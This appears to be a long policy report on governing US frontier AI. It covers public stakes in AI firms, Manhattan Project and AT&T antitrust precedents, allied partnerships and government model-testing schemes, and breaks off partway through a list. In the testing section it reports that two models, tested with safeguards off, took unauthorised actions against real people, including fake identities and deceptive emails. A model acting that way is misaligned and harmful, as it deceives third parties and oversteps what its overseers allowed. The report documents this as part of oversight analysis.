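In November 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to The News International's *OpenAI gets massive funding*. The table applies both percentages to that figure. It assumes that the company issues new shares, its total value doesn't change, and it pays 1% of that value in dividends each year, a rate invented for illustration.

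| | 5% stake | 50% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the stake | $62.5 billion | $625 billion |
| New shares for every 100 existing ones | About 5 | 100 |
| Share left to the existing owners | 95% | 50% |
| Dividends a year | $625 million | $6.25 billion |
| Dividends per American | About $1.80 | About $18 |
| Control | Little, or none if the stake is passive | Enough to block any decision that needs a majority |

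*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, estimates far larger payments of $1,000 or more per person a year. That figure comes from paying out 5% of the $7 trillion fund each year, or $350 billion. But Sanders says the fund would not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. The fund would own half of the companies' shares, and private shareholders would receive the same amount for the other half, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. Sanders has acknowledged that many of them do not yet make a profit.

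Altman's plan would raise money sooner because the government could sell its shares. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value the 5% stakes in six companies at about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year while prices rose 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade, but the fund would then be empty. Hill and Menke prefer a permanent fund that lives off its returns.

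A government that only wants income can also use taxes. The US federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%. A 5% stake would add a claim on about 4% of pre-tax profits, and a 50% stake about 40%. Dario Amodei has suggested taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. The main advantage of shares over a profits tax is that their price can rise before a company makes any profit.

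Neither proposal would give the companies new money, so neither would directly help the United States stay ahead of China. The Sanders bill could also make it harder for them to raise money. Whenever a company sold new shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. If OpenAI raised $10 billion by selling shares, about $5 billion of value would pass from its existing private shareholders to the fund. Companies could borrow instead, but lenders want steady repayments, which an unprofitable company may struggle to make. Sanders might accept slower growth, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

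### Objections to public stakes

In comments collected by Chalfant (2026) in *Debatable*, Senator Angus King of Maine says government stakes in companies create a "built-in conflict of interest". He asks whether officials would pass a rule that cut the profits of a company the government owned. If a safety rule reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would lose $6.25 billion on a 5% stake and $62.5 billion on a 50% stake. The government already has a milder form of this conflict, because lower profits mean less tax revenue.

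Supporters can reply that a separate body could own the shares, as in Sanders's bill. That would keep the regulator's staff away from the investment, but if each household received a cheque that depended on AI companies' profits, voters might oppose the limits Sanders wants the commission to impose. A small stake that gives the government no say in the company is less of a problem.

Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia worries about government contracts. He said that after the Pentagon took stakes in some companies, their competitors suspected that officials would "put their thumb on the scale." Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota fears that the government would tie itself to one or two companies and then find a better product elsewhere. Altman and Sanders both propose taking the same percentage of every large developer, which would answer much of both objections. But a new company outside the scheme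 would still compete against firms the government partly owns. The public would also have a large investment in one industry, and Sanders's fund could not sell if share prices fell.

Other critics object to combining political and corporate power at all. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opposes "big government owning Big Tech" and would rather break up the companies, though he is more open to a sovereign wealth fund. According to Columbia Gorge News, DeHaven argues that Sanders "wants political control" of AI companies. A president with influence over a company's directors could reward political allies or press the company to drop safeguards without issuing an order that a court could review.

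Sanders responds that a few executives already make decisions that affect everyone, and the public can't vote them out. His bill has some protections against political misuse, including published votes and a rule that the president can remove commissioners only for misconduct or neglect. Courts may strike down the removal rule, because the Supreme Court has been narrowing such limits on the president since 2020. The bill also weakens an existing check by barring legal challenges that fault board actions for putting the bill's public goals ahead of profit.

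President Trump's own investments add to the concern. He holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, according to financial disclosures cited by CBS News. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently, but he could still profit from a government purchase that raised Nvidia's share price. Some Democrats asked for documents about earlier deals in 2026, and DeHaven expects the next Congress to investigate the stakes.

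### The Manhattan Project as an organisation

The Manhattan Project gave the government far more control than a shareholding could. The Army Corps of Engineers set it up in August 1942, and General Leslie Groves took charge the following month. Contractors did most of the work, but the government covered the costs and owned the plants and the results. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State. It took a fee of one dollar, partly to avoid a reputation for profiting from war. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide operated the main uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs.

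The project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly 1% of a year's national output, and employed around 125,000 people at its peak. More than four-fifths of the money went to producing uranium and plutonium. Nobody knew which production method would work, so Groves pursued several at once. His top priority rating for scarce materials let him take them ahead of other wartime users.

Officials hid the purpose of the money from most of Congress by placing it under vague headings in the army budget. They told three House leaders in February 1944 and a few senators that June, and these members helped pass the funding without debate. Harry Truman, whose committee had agreed not to investigate, learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. The secrecy worked less well against the Soviet Union, which received designs from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos.

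The project also shows what can happen when few people know enough to question a race. Its original purpose was to build a bomb before Germany did. By late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission had found that Germany was far from having one, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project because of that news. There were still arguments for finishing the bomb, since the war with Japan was not over, but Congress and the public had no chance to consider them.

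The Manhattan Project's budget is the easiest part for a national AI project to copy. One per cent of American output today is about $300 billion. In 2024 Belfield estimated that the computing cluster for a frontier model around 2030 could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that a later one could cost more than $1 trillion. But Groves did not have to take the technology from companies that were already selling it, whereas AI developers have customers, private investors and staff who can resign, and their models are in public use. The Manhattan Project was also due to finish once it had a working bomb. AI developers keep releasing better models, so a secret AI project might have no agreed end and could escape normal oversight for decades.

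Nationalising the developers would be even harder. The Constitution requires fair compensation, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone would cost about $2.75 trillion at the valuations investors were discussing in November 2026. Their researchers might leave after the sale, taking with them much of what the government had paid for. Temporary control would be cheaper. In August 1918 the government took over the telephone and telegraph networks for a year, but it compensated the owners and left most of the managers in place.

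### Belfield's allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, instead proposes that the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies build frontier AI together. The allies would share the cost and contribute things the United States lacks, such as Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese chip factories. Washington would make the final decisions, and the others would have a right to be consulted and could leave. His closest model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds with subcontractors from several countries, though he notes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

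The plan has five phases:

1. The governments agree on funding, partners and a site, and commit to buying the next generation of AI chips, since other customers will already have ordered the current one.
2. The partnership builds a computing cluster, probably in the United States, and trains one frontier model, with risk assessments and tests throughout. Members use the model through a central service, or licensed organisations in each country run their own copies.
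3. If the pilot works, members pay for a larger cluster and a new model, and decide every year or two whether to continue.
4. Private and national projects join. Chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else, so companies that stay out have to work on smaller models or with older chips.
5. The partnership offers rivals such as China evidence about what it is training, under agreements like those for nuclear arms control. The rivals do not become members.

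The first three phases are partnership because companies can refuse to take part. The fourth comes close to constraint because a company that can't buy the chips can't build a frontier model, even though private ones aren't banned. It would also concentrate power further, leaving perhaps one frontier project, compared with the four or so that Belfield counted.

Belfield ranks three options (the allied partnership, private companies and a single national project) on seven qualities, where 1 is best. The ranks are his own judgements.

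| Quality | Private companies | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Security against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safety | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoiding a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peacefulness | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Resistance to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasibility | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project's main weakness is feasibility, because its advantages depend on governments agreeing to start it. The United States would have to share its most valuable technology, and the allies would have to pay for a project they didn't control. Belfield thinks the allies have some bargaining power because they could withhold chips and talent from an American project. But he admits that the allies in East Asia depend on the United States for defence, which makes that threat less believable.

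### The case against a single national project

With a single American project, the government could impose strict security, and American companies would no longer have to race each other. In the race model described earlier, having fewer teams usually reduces risk.

Tighter security also has drawbacks. To resist theft by another state, a project may need to vet its staff, restrict their travel, ban personal devices and make people work in sealed rooms. Belfield expects such rules to hurt recruitment and slow research. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. He argues that it contributed to Cold War panics such as the "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had far more missiles than the United States.

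A national project would also put the most powerful AI systems under one chain of command. A president who wanted to use them against political opponents would need the cooperation of far fewer people than if several companies held them. Congress and the courts could limit this risk only if they knew what the project was doing, and most members of Congress did not know what the Manhattan Project was doing.

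Rivals might respond to a US national project by speeding up their own work, or by attacking the project before it succeeded. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates such a project as low risk for misuse by outsiders but high risk for war, for loss of control over AI, and for locking in harmful values or an authoritarian regime. It rates today's light regulation as high risk for misuse and loss of control, and medium risk for war and lock-in. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier development, and they reject both options. Their ratings still show the main trade-off, which is that a national project might keep dangerous AI away from terrorists but make war between states more likely.

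Belfield thinks including allies would make an American project less threatening, because several governments would find it harder to plan a surprise attack in secret. That may reassure China more about a sudden strike than about its long-term position. The plan would still deny China the best chips, and Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory, would be a key supplier. Beijing might see the partnership as a larger coalition against it.

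## Whether to protect a dominant supplier or break it up

Belfield's allied partnership might leave only one frontier developer outside its rivals' territory. The United States similarly relied on one dominant telephone supplier, AT&T, for most of the twentieth century, except that AT&T was a private company. It was a national champion, a domestic company that a government protects or favours because it thinks the company is vital to national strength. The Pentagon argued in the 1950s and again in 1981 that breaking up AT&T would endanger the country. It prevailed the first time, but AT&T was broken up after the second, so economists have been able to study both outcomes.

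### The bargain of regulated monopoly

AT&T was the parent company of the Bell System. Its operating companies ran telephone networks, its subsidiary Western Electric made their equipment, and Bell Laboratories (Bell Labs) did the research. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, report that in 1956 the Bell System controlled 85% of local and 98% of long-distance telephone facilities in the United States. Western Electric made more than 90% of the country's telecommunications equipment, because the operating companies bought all their equipment from it.

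In return for keeping this market, AT&T let regulators set its prices. They estimated its costs, added a fair return on the money it had invested, and allowed it to charge callers enough to cover the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AT&T's yearly costs were $4 billion and regulators allowed a 6% return on $10 billion of investment, so callers would pay $4.6 billion. If AT&T spent another $100 million on research and the regulators accepted the expense, callers would pay $4.7 billion and AT&T's profit would stay the same. AT&T could therefore afford research with no obvious product, but, like a cost-plus contractor, it had little reason to save money.

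Bell Labs used this freedom well. It employed 6,000 people in 1950, and its scientists invented the transistor in 1947 and the solar cell in 1954. It had also worked on about a thousand military projects during the Second World War, including radar and machines for scrambling messages. After the war, the Bell System ran Sandia National Laboratories, which develops nuclear weapons. The armed forces therefore had access to one of the world's best laboratories, and telephone customers paid for much of its basic research.

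But AT&T also decided which inventions reached the public. In 1934 federal investigators found that it was using fewer than half of the 9,255 patents it owned or controlled. That year Clarence Hickman of Bell Labs developed an answering machine, which AT&T's managers kept secret. They feared that people would make fewer calls if the calls might be recorded, according to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022).

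### The 1949 lawsuit and the 1956 decree

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T for foreclosure, or using control of one market to shut competitors out of another. A competitor could design a better telephone but had almost nobody to sell it to. The department wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment through competitive bidding and license its patents for reasonable fees.

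With the Defense Department's support, AT&T had the lawsuit frozen in 1952 on the grounds that the Korean War effort needed the Bell System. After President Eisenhower took office in 1953, AT&T lobbied to have the case dismissed. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to Attorney General Herbert Brownell that separating Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". Brownell asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and in 1954 the company offered to license its patents.

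The settlement of January 1956 was a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept, and it largely followed that offer. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its 7,820 existing patents without charge. The free licenses excluded General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA because they already exchanged patents with AT&T. AT&T could charge reasonable fees for later patents, and it had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

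Antitrust officials called the decree a "major victory". A House subcommittee investigated it and in 1959 called it "devoid of merit", blaming the Defense Department's lobbying and Brownell's reluctance to pursue the case. Stanley Barnes, the head of the antitrust division, defended the decree, saying it was enough to confine AT&T to a business whose prices the government regulated. Yet in May 1954 he had dismissed patent licensing as "only good window dressing", because Western Electric's position was too strong for competitors to catch up. By the time the public learned from the hearings how officials had reached the deal, it was already in force.

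### What opening the patents did

Watzinger and colleagues tested whether free access to Bell's patents led to more innovation. They counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's, because a new patent must cite the earlier ones it builds on. They compared 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with 70,180 patents from other owners, matched by publication year, technology class and number of citations before 1949.

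The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954. From 1955, when companies could already expect the decree, Bell's patents received more. Every 1,000 Bell patents received about 135 citations a year from other companies, 17% more than the roughly 115 they would have received without the decree. The difference disappeared around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. Watzinger and colleagues value the additional inventions at up to $5.7 billion, but that assumes none of them would have existed without the decree.

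Young companies and individual inventors with few patents gained the most. Their citations of Bell's patents rose 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else. AT&T had preferred to exchange licences with companies that had useful patents of their own, which start-ups usually lacked. The four large companies that already had patent agreements with Bell did not cite its patents more after the decree. This is good evidence that the licences caused the increase, because a general rise in interest in Bell's technologies would have affected those companies too.

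There was no such increase in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. The operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A competitor could now copy Bell's designs for free but still had no customers. When Watzinger and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2020, they again found a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

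The evidence for a lasting effect is less certain than the 17% figure. It comes from comparing the number of new patents in narrow fields that contained Bell patents with the number in neighbouring fields that did not. The number grew about 25% faster in the fields with Bell patents, but the difference began to appear in 1953, before AT&T offered free licences. Some of that growth could have come from the transistor, which AT&T had begun licensing widely in 1952 while it faced the lawsuit.

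The armed forces benefited from this too. Texas Instruments entered the transistor business with a Bell licence, and by the early 1960s it was making integrated circuits for the Minuteman II missile. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore credited the 1949 lawsuit with allowing an independent American chip industry to start. The Defense Department had defended AT&T as a vital supplier, but some of the department's most important later suppliers developed because AT&T had to share its technology.

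AT&T did not cut back its research in response to the decree. Bell Labs grew from 10,000 people in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965 and devoted more of its work to telecommunications. But AT&T could still recover its research costs from callers. An AI developer that had to give its models away would have no such guarantee, so the decree is weak evidence that forced sharing is harmless to the company that shares.

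### The Pentagon's case in 1981

In 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again on similar grounds. By then the company had a million employees and faced competitors such as MCI, which sold long-distance calls carried by microwave towers. MCI's customers still needed AT&T's local lines to make a call. The department accused AT&T of using its control of those lines to keep out rival long-distance companies and equipment makers.

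In a 1981 study, the Defense Department argued that it needed a single company to plan and operate the national network. It said that in an emergency, one manager could reroute calls around damaged lines without first negotiating with other companies. It also warned that if the local and long-distance networks had different owners, each might leave the others to pay for backup equipment. AT&T then used the study as evidence in court.

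Judge Greene (1981), in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co.*, found that the Defense Department had relied almost entirely on AT&T for the technical parts of the study, and that nobody at the agency responsible seemed to have the skills to check them. AT&T was the only company invited to comment on the draft. The agency had not sought out any company that favoured a break-up, although a few firms later asked for meetings and got them. Greene concluded that the agency's staff had improperly helped the government's opponent in a lawsuit, but he did not fault AT&T for answering their questions.

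Greene still admitted the study as evidence, because the Defense Department had held the same view since at least 1956 and would have expressed it without AT&T's help. He gave it less weight than he would have given an independent study. His findings show that the department depended on AT&T too heavily to check the company's claims about what national security required, but they do not show that the department was wrong about the network.

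William Baxter, the Justice Department's antitrust chief under President Reagan, resisted pressure from the Pentagon and others in the administration to settle the case against AT&T. He was in charge because his two superiors had conflicts of interest, according to History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement*. He told AT&T that it could keep Western Electric, Bell Labs and its long-distance network if it gave up the local telephone companies. AT&T agreed in January 1982, partly because it feared that Congress would impose something worse.

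The break-up took effect on 1 January 1984. Seven regional companies took over the local networks and had to give every long-distance company equal access to them. They could buy telephone equipment from anyone but could not make it. The decree also required them to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies, and the government and the telephone companies set up a joint centre to coordinate repairs. These arrangements met part of the Pentagon's concern without keeping the monopoly, but the government and the companies now had to do coordination work that AT&T had previously done internally.

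### Innovation, prices and Bell Labs after the break-up

Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patenting in technologies where Bell had been active with patenting in similar technologies where it had not. The two groups followed the same trend until the settlement. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's technologies than expected from the comparison, or about 1,065 more. The margin of error is wide, from 7% to 31%. Most of the increase came from companies that already held patents, many of them in closely related fields. This suggests they had the skills to compete but had lacked access to customers.

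The regional companies started buying from other suppliers. Western Electric's share of the equipment that Bell's companies bought fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, and the number of telephone equipment makers rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. Free patents had made no clear difference in this part of the market.

| | 1956 decree | 1984 break-up |
|---|---|---|
| Main remedy | Free licences for existing patents | Separate owners for the local networks |
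| Innovation in telephone technology | No clear increase | 19% more patents |
| Innovation in other fields | More patents building on Bell's | Not measured separately |
| Bell's own research | Slightly fewer patents building on its earlier ones | 24% fewer patents, but more highly cited ones |

Many people feared that the break-up would ruin Bell Labs, and Crandall, Nadiri and colleagues recall in *Efficiency and Productivity* predictions that the Labs would lose the ability to do basic research. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated how many patents Bell would have filed without the break-up from a weighted average of patenting at IBM, Kodak and General Electric. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer a year than this estimate. For patents in the top tenth of their field by later citations, Watzinger and Schnitzer used a different average, mostly of General Motors, DuPont and Kodak, and Bell's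 successors filed about 16 more a year than that estimate.

The estimated fall in total patents depends heavily on IBM, which makes up almost half of the first average. The Justice Department dropped its long-running case against IBM on the day it settled with AT&T. If this encouraged IBM to do more research, the comparison exaggerates the fall at Bell. The fear about Bell Labs was premature but may not have been wrong, since the study stops in 1990, too early to measure the labs' later decline under owners that had no captive telephone customers to pay for basic research.

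Economists disagree more about prices. Long-distance calls became cheaper after the break-up, while local service became more expensive because long-distance callers no longer subsidised it as much, according to EBSCO. In *After the Breakup*, Robert Crandall of the Brookings Institution at first credited the move from regulation to competition with raising productivity and making equipment cheaper. But in *The AT&T Divestiture* (2007), he argued that the United States could have had this competition without a break-up. Long-distance prices fell faster in Canada and the European Union, where no government separated the local networks. He attributes most of the American fall to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which cut the fees that long-distance companies paid to use local lines.

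Bumstein (1998), in *Deregulation in the Post-Divestiture Long-Distance Telecommunications Markets*, also found that lower fees, along with equal access, explained much of the fall. Equal access was part of the decree, so the settlement deserves some credit, but a regulator could have required it of an undivided AT&T. Baxter doubted that regulation would work against a company that profited from evading it, and he had some grounds, because the FCC had been trying to open the market for years before the break-up. Canada and Europe show that determined regulators could succeed, at least with long-distance prices. The Canadian and European cases are weaker evidence about equipment, where the American gains in innovation were clearest.

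### RCA and Huawei

The US Navy helped create a national champion in 1919. It had controlled most American radio stations during the First World War and wanted to keep them, but Congress refused. General Electric was then about to sell its long-range transmitters to the British-owned Marconi company, which already dominated international radio. Navy officers persuaded General Electric to set up an American company instead, and the new Radio Corporation of America (RCA) bought Marconi's American business. RCA's rules limited foreigners to a fifth of its shares and let a government representative attend board meetings.

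Within a few years, the Navy had used RCA to end the country's dependence on a foreign company and give the United States control of its overseas radio links. But RCA also pooled its patents with General Electric, AT&T and Westinghouse, which made it hard for other companies to build radios without paying them. The Justice Department sued over this domestic monopoly in 1930, and two years later General Electric and Westinghouse agreed to give up their shares in RCA.

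When fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks arrived in the late 2010s, the United States had the opposite problem, because it had no major domestic manufacturer of the radio equipment they use. Western Electric and Bell Labs had become part of Lucent, which merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. The Finnish company Nokia bought the combined business in 2016. The leading 5G suppliers were Huawei and ZTE of China, Nokia, Ericsson of Sweden and Samsung of South Korea.

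American officials feared that Beijing could use Huawei's equipment to spy on networks or shut them down, which Huawei denied. In 2020 Congress ordered a programme to pay small telephone companies to replace Chinese equipment, and eventually gave it almost $5 billion. In 2022 the FCC stopped approving new Huawei and ZTE equipment for sale. Attorney General William Barr suggested in 2020 that the United States and its allies take a controlling stake in Nokia or Ericsson, but the government did not.

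This is hard to blame on the 1984 break-up, even though the break-up took away Western Electric's guaranteed customers. Its successor, Lucent, was still one of the world's largest equipment makers in the late 1990s and declined after the telecommunications crash of 2001. A protected Western Electric might have survived to build 5G equipment, though perhaps at prices that few foreign customers would have paid. The United States could ban Huawei without an American replacement because it could trust Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung to supply the equipment instead.

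### The case for competition in AI

Supporters of national champions in AI point to Bell Labs as proof that a dominant company can serve the nation. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, has said there is no evidence that monopolies hold back American innovation, and called breaking up the large technology companies a bad experiment to try during a growing conflict with China. On this view, a break-up would cause disruption at once, while the benefits of competition might take years to arrive, as they did after AT&T's break-up in 1984.

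Sitaraman and Pascal answer in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator) that AT&T was a regulated monopoly with public duties that no AI company has, and that its regulated profits paid for Bell Labs. They also doubt that companies always act in the national interest, since many of the largest have business in China or depend on factories there. A government with only one supplier may have to pay whatever that supplier charges, as the Pentagon found after its contractors merged. The supplier's owner could also withhold a service over a political disagreement, a risk they illustrate with Elon Musk's control of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine.

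The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports this last argument, whichever side was right. Hegseth could give up Claude because OpenAI, Google and xAI offered similar models. If Anthropic had been the national champion, the Pentagon would have had to accept its limits, force it to cooperate or do without. Competition also gave Anthropic some protection, because the company had many other customers and could survive losing one.

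Sitaraman and Pascal propose rules like those that once governed railways and telephones. Structural separation would stop a company from owning both essential infrastructure and the businesses that depend on it. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, might have to stop developing models, and chipmakers might have to stay out of both cloud computing and model development. Non-discrimination rules would make chipmakers and cloud providers serve every customer on equal terms. Sitaraman and Pascal would also limit foreign ownership and have the government build its own computing centres and models so that it never had to rely entirely on companies.

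The Biden administration endorsed part of this thinking. The AI Now Institute notes that Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, distanced the administration from national champions in an April 2023 speech, but argues that its AI policies did not follow through. One example is the National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme to give researchers access to computing power. Sitaraman and Pascal point out that it relies on contributions from the dominant companies, so it offers little independence from them.

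Their argument is stronger for computing than for models. They describe an industry with one main designer of AI chips, three large cloud providers and a handful of model developers. The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and constantly release new models, whereas a company with no rivals may become complacent. The AT&T case suggests that a more useful test than size is whether a company controls something its competitors cannot get elsewhere. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent computing power to AI developers while building models themselves. But because there are three of them, a developer that one turns away may be able to go to another, which MCI could not do.

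### The reply that frontier training needs scale

Training a frontier model requires an enormous computing cluster and costs about the same whether the model has a thousand users or a billion. A larger company can spread that cost over more customers, so breaking up a developer could leave two companies that each struggle to pay for the next model.

Suppose a company needs 90 days to train a model on its 100,000 chips. If a court split it into two equal companies, each would have 50,000 chips and would need at least 180 days to train the same model. The extra 90 days is close to the lead over China that Raschka measured in December 2026. The two companies could raise money and buy more chips, but not immediately. They might also find cheaper methods, as Chinese developers with fewer chips have done.

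This is a strong objection to splitting a model developer in half, but it doesn't apply in the same way to the 1984 remedy. Separating a cloud provider from its model business would leave the computing cluster intact, and the model business could rent it. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier largely on computing power rented from larger companies, so a developer does not have to own its cluster.

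Separation would also have drawbacks. Google designs its chips, cloud service and models together, and might work more slowly if different companies owned them. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, as Amazon and Google did in Anthropic, partly because the developers would spend much of the money on the investors' cloud services. A ban on cloud providers owning stakes in developers would have blocked these investments, which helped create Google's strongest competitors in AI. A non-discrimination rule would be less disruptive, but regulators would have to judge whether a cloud provider had a good reason to serve one customer before another when chips were scarce.

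Free licensing, the 1956 remedy, would require developers to publish their models' weights or license them cheaply. As with Bell's patents, small companies would probably benefit most. But AT&T's patents were already public documents, and the decree changed only who could use them without paying. Chinese developers would get published weights on the same day as American start-ups, and no one could recall the weights if the model turned out to be dangerous. Licensing only to vetted American companies would reduce that risk, but the weights could then be stolen from more places.

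Watzinger and Schnitzer are cautious about applying their own results. They warn in *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (ProMarket, 2023) that break-ups can be enormously costly and make sense only if the benefits are large and no cheaper remedy would achieve them. A break-up of AT&T met that standard better than a break-up of AI companies would today, because regulators had already spent decades trying other remedies on AT&T.

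### Hawley's bills and the antitrust cases

Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who opposes government ownership of AI companies, would go further than most of his party. In 2021 he introduced a bill to ban all mergers and acquisitions by companies worth more than $100 billion. A second bill that year would have stopped the owners of large search engines and online marketplaces from promoting their own products there. Neither bill passed. Hawley's main concern is these companies' power over Americans, so he might want a break-up even if it slowed innovation.

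The objection about scale hardly applies to a merger ban, which would not shrink any existing developer. The ban would stop the largest companies from buying competitors that are still small. But many investors fund start-ups in the hope of selling them to a larger company, and some might invest less if the richest buyers could no longer bid.

The main federal monopoly cases against large technology companies, filed between 2020 and 2024, concern older businesses such as search, advertising, social networks, shopping and phones. The search case has affected AI the most. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped the request about the AI stakes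 in March 2025.

Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome in September 2025, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. Instead, he barred Google from exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. This is closer to the 1956 decree than to the 1984 break-up, since Google stays whole but has to share some of its data. The ban on exclusive deals also gives competitors a better chance of reaching customers than the 1956 patent licences did.

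In a separate case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising market, and the Justice Department asked her to order Google to sell its advertising exchange. Meta won its case that November, when Judge James Boasberg found that it had no current monopoly in social networking. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also accused Amazon of illegally protecting its position in online retail, in a case scheduled for trial in February 2027.

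In January 2025, FTC staff also reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for AI developers to change cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about a competitor. Six months later, in its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review investigations begun under Biden to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation".

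## Voluntary testing and safety agreements

Companies must obey antitrust law, but the Trump administration has relied mostly on voluntary agreements with developers to check AI models for dangers. By December 2026 it had three such arrangements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for their developers. Trump ordered a separate early-access scheme in June, and in September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies.

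| | CAISI's agreements | Early-access scheme | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer provides | Models before and after release, often without their usual safeguards | Models that are nearly ready for launch | Evidence for an auditor it chooses |
| Who tests | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | Officials from several agencies | The company's own staff and the auditor |
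| What they look for | Abilities and risks that affect national security | Mainly hacking ability | Whether the company's safety controls work |
| Time allowed | No fixed period announced | Up to 30 days | No end date for the audit |
| Who sees the results | The government and the developer, and sometimes the public until June 2026 | The government and the developer | A committee of the company's board |
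| If testers find a danger | The developer decides what to change | The order creates no power to block release | The company must fix it, but faces no set penalty |

### CAISI's agreements

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after a 2023 executive order. The institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it and changed its priorities, but the institute kept testing models. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the administration had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit its AI Action Plan.

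Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. If the ordinary version refuses to write an attack program, testers learn that the safeguard works, but not what the model could do if someone bypassed it. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released. It can also test in classified settings, where officials can compare a model's answers with secrets they could not show most of the developer's staff.

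Testing a model without its safeguards has its own risks. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute gave two models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards for a cybersecurity test. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours and began building tighter network controls.

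If CAISI finds a danger, it can warn the developer and other agencies but can't stop the release. NIST describes the result as "voluntary product improvements". The public may never hear about the problem because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the 2024 agreements did not provide for publishing test results. CAISI published some findings, including an evaluation of a DeepSeek model. But in June 2026 administration officials told it to pause its public reports, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

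Officials have good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a computer system could help someone repeat the attack. But CAISI could leave out the method and still report how serious the danger was and whether the developer fixed it. Without that information, outsiders can't tell what the 40 evaluations achieved.

### Executive Order 14409

The administration became more interested in testing after Anthropic revealed Mythos's hacking abilities in April 2026. By early May, officials were considering a plan to make the Pentagon test every model used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). They also drafted an executive order that would have given the government access to the most capable models 90 days before release.

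Trump was due to sign the order in late May but postponed it after the industry and David Sacks objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Senior aides then persuaded him that he could not put it off indefinitely. He signed it on 2 June with the 90 days cut to 30 and few other substantive changes, as WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* recounts.

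The order, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with four steps:

1. Officials develop a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
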